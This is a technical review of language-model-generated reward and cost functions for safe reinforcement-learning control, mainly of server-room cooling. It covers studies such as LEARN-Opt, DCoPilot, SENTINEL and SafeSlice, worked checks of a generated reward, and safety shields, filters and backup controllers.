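Misreadings are easier to catch when the two pieces of code come from independent readings of the requirement. Suppose a model and a person each misread a requirement one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent of cases, and even then their mistakes may differ enough to reveal the problem. If the model writes both pieces of code from the same reading, both are wrong in 10 percent of cases, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem because they agree.

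LEARN-Opt provides some evidence that letting the model choose its own measures of success can worsen results. The model writes three separate evaluators, each with its own measure and ranking code, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Cardenoso and Caarls also ran a version with measures they had defined themselves, such as the robot's speed. For the four-legged robot, this raised the average speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and cut the standard deviation between searches from 2.50 to 0.41. A simulated quadcopter's average distance from its hover target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. Two other tasks barely improved, and pole balancing got slightly worse.

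LEARN-Opt's best results also depend on human measures. The model's evaluators chose the winner of each of ten searches, but the researchers used their own measures to identify the best of the ten winners. An operator with only the model's evaluators would have had to choose among the winners without those measures.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a safety requirement in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They asked GPT-4o to write rewards for a racing-game driver that wins while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Without telling GPT-4o, they also set limits on the time a car could spend touching other cars or off the track, based on the worst results among five drivers trained with Sony's expert-written reward.

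In each of four rounds, a vision-language model compared the trained drivers and picked the best. Then a researcher in one version, and a language model in another, described that driver's faults. The final drivers stayed within the limits in all ten repetitions with the researcher's comments, but in only three of ten with the model's.

The model was still a fairly good judge. It agreed with human judges on 74 percent of pairs, and the human judges agreed with one another on 79 percent. One likely reason for the poor result is that a comparison only shows which of two drivers is better, and both may be over the limit. Safety requirements are absolute, so an evaluation has to measure how far each driver is from the limit as well as rank the drivers.

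Model-written success criteria sometimes work. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes ELEVATE, a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 writes the reward, the training schedule and the success criteria for a four-legged robot with an arm. The resulting programs succeeded in at least 98.4 percent of simulated runs on five tasks. Two tasks were also tested on the real robot, which succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on one and 16 of 20 on the other. People can see whether the robot did the job, so these trials provide a check that the model did not write. It is harder to see whether a controller has met a temperature limit in a contract, because a room at 28 °C looks the same as one at 26 °C.

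### Lower cost without foresight

Most of these studies measure whether a controller completes its task, so they provide little direct evidence about safety. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured collisions. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, to compare pictures of a simulated car with descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes, rather than asking a model to write code.

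The team added the safe-scene score to the reward as a small bonus and used the danger score to update the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the cost. They hoped CLIP would detect danger before a collision, whereas the ordinary cost is incurred only when the car hits something. The cost budget was 25, and the team counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100.

| Driving task | Catastrophes without CLIP (%) | Catastrophes with CLIP (%) | Training runs per method |
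|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, light traffic and small map | 14.0 | 32.7 | 3 |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0 | 28.0 | 5 |
| MetaDrive, dense traffic and large map | 31.6 | 19.4 | 10 |
| Bullet, reaching a goal among hazards | 13.2 | 12.7 | 6 |

The improvement in dense traffic is hard to explain by chance, but its size is uncertain. When the team trained a second set of controllers with the same settings, the catastrophe rate in dense traffic differed by 8 points. Part of the improvement may come from cars that did very little. With CLIP, 28.6 percent of episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 percent without it.

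CLIP did not provide the early warning. In a separate racing simulation, the danger score was on average lower in the moments before a collision than at other times. Even a perfect detector would have failed, because the algorithm averaged the score over all the episodes in a training round before updating the multiplier, which removed the information about when the danger arose. The danger score shifted the effective budget of 25 by about 0.001.

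In the racing simulation, the car did not complete any of the route's seven stages in any of the 1,000 test episodes. Across the methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to the distance travelled, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had hardly moved. Tetteh and Fleming did not test for early warning in MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred, and the cause of the improvement is still unknown.

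A cost function written as code can lose timing information in the same way. If it flags a rack that is heating up quickly but the training program uses only the daily average, the flag arrives too late for the learning algorithm to link it to the action that caused the heating, so the algorithm needs the cost at every step.

There is also little evidence about unsafe motion. Two Stanford students measured it directly in a course project, which deserves less weight than a research paper. They had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated robot arm and counted the steps where a command was excessively strong or changed abruptly from the previous one.

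On a task where the arm slides an object to a target, the first reward was minus the distance to the target, with a small penalty for strong commands. It had no bonus for success, so stopping just short of the target scored almost as high as reaching it, and only 14 percent of attempts succeeded. Revision raised this to 64 percent and made the reward a much better guide to success. It did not make the reward a better description of safe motion, and abrupt changes rose from 8.8 to 14.3 percent of steps.

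The students then added penalties for rough motion. On the sliding task, these cut abrupt changes to 4.8 percent of steps and barely affected the success rate. When the arm had to pick up an object and move it, the same penalties reduced the success rate from 52 to 3 percent. Abrupt changes almost disappeared, but excessively strong commands rose from 15.5 to 59.2 percent of steps even though the reward penalised them. A safety term that works on one task can therefore fail on another, even with the same robot.

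### What better prompts and models have fixed

Broken code is now mostly a minor problem. In the comparison of three models, all the accepted functions ran, and the two Claude models needed no retries. Automatic checks rejected 29 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts before training, mostly because the program could not find a function in the reply or the code imported a forbidden library. Model calls for the whole comparison cost about $9.49.

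Giving the model a complete interface description has also largely removed errors from guessing names and codes. Engineers can now avoid flooding more easily by warning against it in the prompt. With a full prompt, controllers trained on the first rewards from Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 91.1 and 99.5 percent of DoorKey-8×8 episodes, respectively. Those trained on Haiku's first rewards, written with a basic prompt, had averaged 58.3 percent on the same task.

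These gains apply to faults that someone can recognise from the code and documentation. Neither contains all the facts needed to identify unwritten requirements, set the relative weights of competing goals or predict how a controller will behave in untested conditions.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*When the World Is the Test Suite* points out that instructions for physical tasks usually leave out details such as how far a drawer must open or what counts as finishing safely. In one of the systems it covers, some of an agent's failures came from success criteria that the instruction omitted or contradicted. Similarly, *DrEureka*'s robot dragged a hip along the ground until the prompt mentioned safety.

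Su and colleagues also warn that different models, or the same model with different prompts, may turn one ambiguous sentence into substantially different rewards. They argue this without measuring it, and list sensitivity to paraphrasing as a question for future research. An operator can test this on a small scale by rewording a requirement five ways, generating a cost function from each and comparing the results on the same temperature log. Any disagreement points to something the requirement leaves unspecified.

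Better models will probably fill such gaps with more sensible assumptions, but they still can't determine whether a particular tenant accepted a two-hour grace period unless someone supplies that information. This is an inference, because no study here measures how often newer models miss unstated safety requirements.

### Relative weights

The Gran Turismo study gives direct evidence that weights remain difficult to choose. Each reward GPT-4o generated was a weighted sum of simpler terms. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues took the best reward and adjusted the weights of all the others to match it as closely as possible. The average correlation with the best reward was then almost 1. GPT-4o had thus found nearly the same terms each time, and much of the difference between good and bad rewards lay in the weights. The team calls the choice of weights an open problem. It did not train new drivers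 on the adjusted rewards, so the possible gain is unknown.

Several systems now use other software to set the numerical values in reward functions. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) adds numerical optimisation tools because language models are weak at tuning continuous values. *ERFSL* (2026) has a model write one reward term for each requirement, tests each term separately, and then searches for the weights, starting from five sets that bring the terms to a similar scale.

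A similar scale is a sensible starting point for goals that may be traded against each other, such as energy and water. It would be wrong for a firm limit, because a small energy saving could then offset a small violation. No one has tested whether newer models choose safer weights for such limits. The method with a separate cost and budget avoids this question for the limit, because training adjusts the limit's weight, but the operator must still decide how to balance the remaining goals.

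### Conditions outside the tests

Rewards can fit the conditions of the search too closely. LEARN-Opt used one random seed for all its training runs. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer, its best reward kept the drawer open for 82 percent of steps with that seed but 52 percent with four new seeds, though nothing else had changed. The average for winning rewards fell from 36 to 15 percent.

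A new season or a fuller room is a much larger change, and most of these experiments test nothing comparable. Tetteh and Fleming drew even their MetaDrive test scenarios from the training pool. *DCoPilot* did test other conditions, and adding results from the extremes of the operating range reduced temperature violations in four of its five task families.

This suggests that stronger models will not solve the problem by themselves. They may have more general information about cooling, and a good simulator could supply much of what they lack. But if a model has no measurements from a room with 150 servers, any fixed weight it writes depends on a guess about how much power one more degree of cooling takes there.

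## Checking the reward, the trained controller and the running system

An engineer can often recover such a guess from the code with a little arithmetic. Li and colleagues print one of the reward functions that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for *DCoPilot*, for the task of keeping one server room at an agreed temperature while saving energy. Its lines of code reduce to

$$R = \operatorname{clip}\left(1 - \frac{|T - T_{\text{target}}|}{5} - \frac{0.5\,P}{100{,}000}\right)$$

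where T is the room temperature and P is the combined power of the servers, air-conditioning units, chillers and pumps. The clip step turns any result below −1 into −1 and any result above 1 into 1.

### Reading a generated reward by hand

P is probably in watts, although the code does not give a unit. An older reward with the same divisor of 100,000 uses watts. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues at IBM wrote that reward by hand for a simulated data centre in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018). The data centre drew roughly 100 kilowatts, so the power term was close to 1. If P were in kilowatts, the power penalty for a 700-kilowatt room would be only 0.0035 points, and the controller would gain almost no reward by saving energy.

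With power measured in watts, the reward subtracts 0.2 points for 1 °C of error and the same amount for 40 kilowatts of power. A controller trained on this reward therefore scores higher by letting the temperature drift whenever removing the last 1 °C of error takes more than 40 kilowatts.

The clip causes a more serious problem, because a room that uses a lot of power reaches the floor of −1 even at the right temperature:

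| Total power | Reward at the target temperature | Error at which the reward reaches −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 0.5 | 7.5 °C |
| 200 kW | 0.0 | 5.0 °C |
| 300 kW | −0.5 | 2.5 °C |
| 400 kW | −1.0 | 0 °C |
| 700 kW | −1.0 | Always at −1 |

At 700 kilowatts, the reward is −1 whether the room is at 22 °C or 40 °C, so the controller has nothing to learn from. At 300 kilowatts, the reward still guides the controller near the target, but a room 3 °C too warm gets the same reward as one 10 °C too warm.

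The reward would work in one of Li and colleagues' examples, where the room's heat load is 80 or 120 kilowatts, but not in another, where it rises from 700 to 900 kilowatts. They report no such failure, and *DCoPilot*'s violation cost on this task was close to zero. The problem is inferred from the printed code, which may not be the version their search selected.

Removing the clip would restore the signal in a large room. Leaving out the servers' power might not be enough, because at the energy score of 1.63 that *DCoPilot* achieved on this task, a room with 700 kilowatts of servers would need about 440 kilowatts for everything else, which is still above 400.

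The reward also has no term for crossing the agreed limit. Suppose the target is 24 °C, the limit is 27 °C and power is constant at 100 kilowatts. A room that stays at 26.9 °C never breaks the limit and loses 0.58 points per step for its temperature. A room that spends half its time at 24 °C and half at 29 °C loses only 0.50 on average, so it gets a higher reward despite breaking the limit half the time. Setting the target to 27 °C doesn't solve this, because the controller is then rewarded for keeping the room at the limit, where any upward fluctuation is a violation.

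Finally, the controller has little influence over the servers' power. If the workload rises by 50 kilowatts, the reward falls by 0.25, more than it would for a 1 °C error. These changes obscure the effect of the controller's actions until training averages them out. However, server fans can speed up in a warm room, and a reward that excluded all server power would not include the extra power they use. Subtracting only an estimate of the power the workload needs would keep the fans' power in the reward.

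### Five checks before training

The same questions apply to any generated reward, and an engineer with a calculator can answer most of them in under an hour.

| Check | How to do it | Result for the printed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Put in a typical reading for each variable and see whether each term has a sensible size | Sensible in watts, negligible in kilowatts |
| Exchange rates | Work out how much of one term offsets one unit of another | 1 °C offsets 40 kW |
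| Saturation | Compute the reward at the smallest and largest loads, and at small and large errors | Constant above 400 kW |
| Behaviour at the limit | Compare the reward just inside the limit, just outside it and far outside it | Nothing changes at the limit |
| Outside influences | Vary each reading that the controller cannot affect | 50 kW of extra workload outweighs 1 °C |

Adding up each term over a whole day, as well as over one step, also exposes reward flooding.

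Exchange rates between temperature and power vary widely among hand-written rewards. *SINERGYM* (2024), which describes a simulator for building control, includes a data-centre reward that penalises temperatures outside 18 to 27 °C. With its published weights and power measured in watts, one degree outside the range lowers the reward as much as 20 kilowatts of power use. In Moriyama and colleagues' reward, the rate depends on the temperature. The first degree above their target of 23.5 °C lowers the reward as much as about 44 kilowatts, but the fourth only as much as about 11, so the incentive to cool the room weakens as it gets hotter.

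Their printed formula also has a minus sign in front of the term that should be highest at the target temperature. The text and the plot describe this term as a reward, so the sign is presumably a misprint. A language model that copied the formula would write code that penalises the ideal temperature, and the third and fourth checks would both reveal the error.

Research on self-driving cars has used similar checks. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) sets out eight simple sanity checks, applies them to rewards from 19 publications and finds several common patterns of poor design. For ten of the publications, the team tried to establish every detail of the reward and the task, which usually required detailed correspondence with the authors, whereas an engineer with generated code at least has the complete reward formula.

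An engineer can also test how a reward ranks whole runs. The acceptance tests on labelled examples check which states a cost function flags, so they cannot detect that a reward ranks half a day at 29 °C above a full day at 26.9 °C. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of runs matches people's preferences and requires no training.

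The score needs enough comparisons to be reliable. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues used it to filter rewards before training and later tested it on random subsets of 400 comparisons made by a vision-language model. It predicted which trained drivers the model would rank higher only when the subset was large enough, and the team concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. Although a perfect score on a few runs with known answers proves little, the test is still worth trying because one wrong ranking can reveal a mistake.

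### Measuring violations without the reward

The total reward a controller earns cannot reveal a mistake in the reward. Engineers should therefore also measure violations, using measures written directly from the requirement. For a server room, useful measures to calculate from the recorded temperatures include the minutes above 27 °C at the hottest inlet, the highest reading and the longest unbroken period above the limit.

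Independent measures also involve choices the operator should know about. Li and colleagues use "violation thresholds" of 1 °C for temperature and 5 percentage points for humidity to compute violation costs. If these are tolerances around the agreed values, a room that is 0.9 °C too warm all day has a violation cost of zero.

Each operating condition needs its own results, as Moriyama and colleagues' experiments show. They trained one controller on a year of weather from San Francisco and another on weather from San Francisco, Colorado and Florida. They tested both on five US locations and compared them with the simulator's built-in controller.

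| Controller | Average power | Readings between 22 and 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in | 126.2 kW | 100% |
| Trained on one location | 102.3 kW | 88.2% |
| Trained on three locations | 98.3 kW | 99.6% |

The two learned controllers look similar on power alone. Even the better one left the range in 0.4 percent of readings, equivalent to about 35 hours a year, whereas the built-in controller never did.

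The locations included in the 88.2 percent average also differed in how much the room temperature varied. For the controller trained on one location, the standard deviation of the room temperature averaged 0.5 °C in San Francisco and Florida but 1.9 °C in Colorado, Chicago and Washington. If nearly all the readings outside the range came from those three places, about a fifth of their readings were outside it.

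An engineer could not have predicted the failures from average outdoor temperatures either. The controller did badly in Washington, where the average of 12.6 °C is close to San Francisco's 13.8 °C, but did well in Florida, where the average is 22.3 °C. The team kept updating the controller during these tests, so a fixed version might have behaved differently.

For a firm limit, the worst result matters most, and a short test can easily miss it. A controller that breaks the limit on one day in ten has a 4 percent chance of completing 30 independent test days without a violation. Engineers should therefore include the days most likely to cause a violation in the test.

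### Why a language model should not be the only judge

One way to check the recordings is to ask a language model whether each run was safe. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with formal checks on simulated household robots controlled by language models. Its safety rules are formulas in temporal logic, such as one that forbids the microwave from being on while it contains metal. A program runs the robot several times on the same task, merges the runs into a tree of possible outcomes and searches the tree for violations. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led to it.

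When Claude Opus 4.7 judged the runs, it labelled 95 percent of the safe ones correctly but missed nearly 83 percent of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or attributing the problem to the wrong part of the run. In a separate test of the same model as a robot controller, 55 percent of runs were safe. If that proportion applied here and the model approved every unsafe run it missed, it would approve about 52 safe runs and 37 unsafe ones out of every 100. An approved run would then have a 58 percent chance of being safe, compared with 55 percent for all runs.

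The team also let the robot's model revise its actions up to three times, using feedback from the formal checks or the judge. The share of tasks completed rose by 11.3 percentage points with formal feedback and 12.3 with the judge's. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 points with formal feedback but only 5.2 with the judge's. In one case, a spoon was already in the microwave when the task began. The model failed to correct its plan in three attempts with the judge's feedback, but with formal feedback it had the robot remove the spoon on the second attempt.

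Formal checks can only find violations of the rules they contain, in the runs they examine. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects violations but does not guarantee safety. The method also needs correct formulas. When Opus 4.7 translated the written rules into temporal logic, it made no grammatical errors, but only 76.4 percent of its formulas meant the same as the correct ones. The best model tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 84.5 percent.

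A short program can compare a server room's sensor log with its temperature limits, so a language-model judge is rarely needed for this check. A language model may still detect a hazard that no rule covers, but its approval should not replace a measurement.

### From soft adherence to a safety layer

A reward influences a controller only during training. The trained controller is a neural network that turns readings into actions, and it doesn't compute the reward or block dangerous actions. If the room enters a state that was rare in training, the controller may choose badly, however large the penalty was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, *DCoPilot* provides only "soft constraint adherence", with no worst-case guarantee during operation. They leave a run-time safety layer to future work.

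The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of safety layer. A *shield* rejects or replaces an unsafe action. A *safety filter* changes an action only as much as needed to satisfy a condition. *Runtime assurance* switches to a trusted backup controller when the system leaves its normal operating range.

*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a filter for cooling that uses a model of the room's physics. For a proposed action a, such a filter solves

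$$\min_{a'} \; \|a' - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{T}_{\text{next}}(s, a') \le 27$$

where s is the current state and the constraint uses the model's prediction of the next temperature. Suppose a room is at 26.8 °C, the servers will add 0.6 °C over the next step, and every 10 percent of fan speed removes 0.1 °C. If the controller proposes 30 percent, the predicted temperature is 27.1 °C, so the filter raises the speed to 40 percent. The prediction is then exactly 27.0 °C.

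If the servers actually add 0.8 °C, the room still reaches 27.2 °C. A safety margin of 0.2 °C would prevent this but would raise the fan speed to 60 percent. If the room starts at 27.5 °C, even full speed cools it only to 27.1 °C, so no action satisfies the constraint and the filter needs a separate rule for that case. The filter also enforces whatever limit someone has programmed, so if the requirement was misread, it will enforce the wrong limit.

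### SafeSlice: a reward and a latency predictor

In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) measured how much a safety layer adds to a hand-written reward based on a service-level agreement. Their controller divides a mobile network's capacity among slices for video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. Half the weight in the reward goes to saving capacity and half to keeping latency low. The latency part uses an S-shaped curve centred on each slice's acceptable latency.

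Before each action takes effect, a separate model predicts the average latency it would cause. The model learned from simulated records of network conditions, actions and the resulting latencies. If the prediction exceeds the limit for any slice, the layer chooses the closest action whose predictions are all within the limits.

The team tested the system with familiar and unfamiliar traffic, with the gaming latency limit at its training value of 10 ms or tightened to 5 ms. A controller with the same reward but no safety layer failed to meet the long-term latency requirement in all four combinations. *SafeSlice* met it, and reduced momentary violations by up to 93.24 percent compared with the baselines. It used more capacity than the controller without the layer, which saved capacity partly by breaking the latency limits.

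Nagib and colleagues conclude that putting the constraints in the reward is not enough. Their results show this only for one reward with equal weights, and a heavier latency weight might have narrowed the gap. They also tested a Lagrangian method, which treated latency as a separate cost during training. It worked well in familiar conditions but struggled to prevent momentary violations when traffic or limits changed. A separate cost therefore makes the objective clearer, but the controller still needs protection during operation.

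The layer depends on its predictor, whose typical error was 4.42 on test latencies between 0 and 50, presumably in milliseconds. If errors of that size followed a normal distribution, an action would need a predicted latency below about 2.7 ms to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the 10 ms limit, and no prediction would be low enough for the 5 ms limit. The errors may be smaller at low latencies, since the team reports that a perfect predictor performed about the same, but *SafeSlice* did worse under the tighter limit, and the team suggests prediction error as a cause.

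The layer checks the average latency of a slice's users over a 100 ms window, so an individual user can exceed the limit without triggering the layer. The published algorithm also specifies no action for when the network is so overloaded that every option breaks a limit.

### A generated reward and a shield on a cruise ship

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning based Optimization of a Cruise Ship Energy Management System*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, Shahinas (2025) combined a shield with a reward written by a language model. The thesis covers a ship's heating, ventilation, air conditioning and battery, and the requirements include keeping cabins between 22 and 25 °C. GPT-4 wrote the reward and a separate cost function, then revised both based on results from trained controllers.

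The shield predicts the effect of each action the controller proposes. If the action would break a rule, the shield discards it and draws another from the controller. The table shows average results for a simulated day, with standard deviations. One controller ran fixed settings, and the others learned from a hand-written or generated reward.

| Controller | Energy (MWh) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
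| Fixed settings | 7.0 ± 2.5 | 388.5 ± 151.0 |
| Hand-written reward | 6.7 ± 3.3 | 167.0 ± 139.8 |
| Generated reward | 10.9 ± 4.6 | 72.1 ± 83.7 |
| Hand-written reward and shield | 6.4 ± 3.0 | 64.4 ± 55.5 |
| Generated reward and shield | 11.5 ± 4.8 | 48.9 ± 47.7 |

The generated reward cut violations by more than half but used 63 percent more energy than the hand-written one. The hand-written reward with the shield led to slightly fewer violations than the generated reward alone, without the extra energy. With the shield in place, switching to the generated reward reduced violations by another 24 percent but raised energy use by 80 percent. Shahinas considers the shield with the hand-written reward the best overall result. The generated reward seems to have used too much energy for the safety it added, which is the kind of fault that the checks before training can reveal.

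Even the safest combination had about 49 violations a day, presumably because resampling did not always find a safe action. The count depends on how many rules the program checks, so it does not convert directly to minutes of danger.

These results also overstate how well the shield works. It predicts the effect of each action with a *surrogate model*, a neural network that imitates a slower physical simulation. The tests ran in the same surrogate, so the shield's predictions were exact. *Towards Safe World Models* warns about a similar problem, in which the planner and the model that should check it share an error.

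Shahinas also tested the shield in the original physical simulation, where a day takes four hours to compute. With the generated reward, violations fell from 77 to 66, or 14 percent, compared with 32 percent in the surrogate. Each figure comes from a single simulated day, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The shield also counted the violations, so a miscoded rule would affect both the protection and the violation count.

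The surrogate also captures little of how one step affects the next, because it predicts conditions mainly from the current weather, time and settings. A real room stores heat, so a shield built on such a model may not detect that an action will lead to a violation an hour later.

The controller did much worse when the shield was active during training, probably because the controller never experienced the consequences of unsafe actions. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* recommends a physics-based layer during training to limit violations while the controller explores. In a simulator, where violations are harmless, the ship results favour leaving the shield off until training is over.

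### Testing actions in a digital twin

A more accurate simulator should make a better shield. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a *digital twin*, a simulation kept aligned with the real data centre by a stream of sensor data. Several trained controllers each propose an action, and the twin simulates the results. The system moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe one, then selects the best action. An engineer can approve the choice, change it or switch to a conservative strategy.

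The human review is partly a response to declining trust in AI. The paper cites an industry survey in which the share of data-centre operators who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

In tests on the twin rather than the physical data centre, the best controller used 4.09 percent less energy than conventional rules and kept server inlets between 18 and 27 °C throughout. These tests cannot show whether the twin is accurate. Its average error was 0.97 percent for the air returning to the cooling units and 1.86 percent for the cooling plant's power. Zhang and colleagues do not list an error for the server inlet temperature, which the agreement limits. An operator should measure that error separately, particularly near 27 °C, and use it to set the safety margin.

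### Backup controllers and response time

When no small correction is enough, the layer needs a safe fallback. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows an action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. On a simple pole-balancing task, this kept every run safe at full reward. On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the shield also maintained perfect safety, but it intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted on its own. The paper concludes that practical performance depends on the quality of the backup and how many states it can provably recover from.

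In a server room, a layer that always ordered full cooling would similarly protect the servers but waste everything the controller had learned about saving energy. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields often replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, ignoring how the choice affects later performance. Their shield simulates safe actions a few steps ahead and favours those that lead to better results. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead was sometimes enough to find the best route.

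Engineers should log how often a safety layer intervenes and why. Frequent interventions suggest that the controller did not learn from the reward to stay within the limit, or that the layer intervenes when it doesn't need to. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms, response time, safety margins and successful recoveries alongside task performance.

*DCoPilot*'s controllers make a decision every 15 minutes. If a cooling unit fails and a densely packed room warms by 0.3 °C a minute, the temperature rises by 4.5 °C between two decisions. A layer that checks only the controller's proposed actions would not detect this rise until the next decision, so the room also needs a monitor that reads the sensors continuously and can start the backup cooling on its own.
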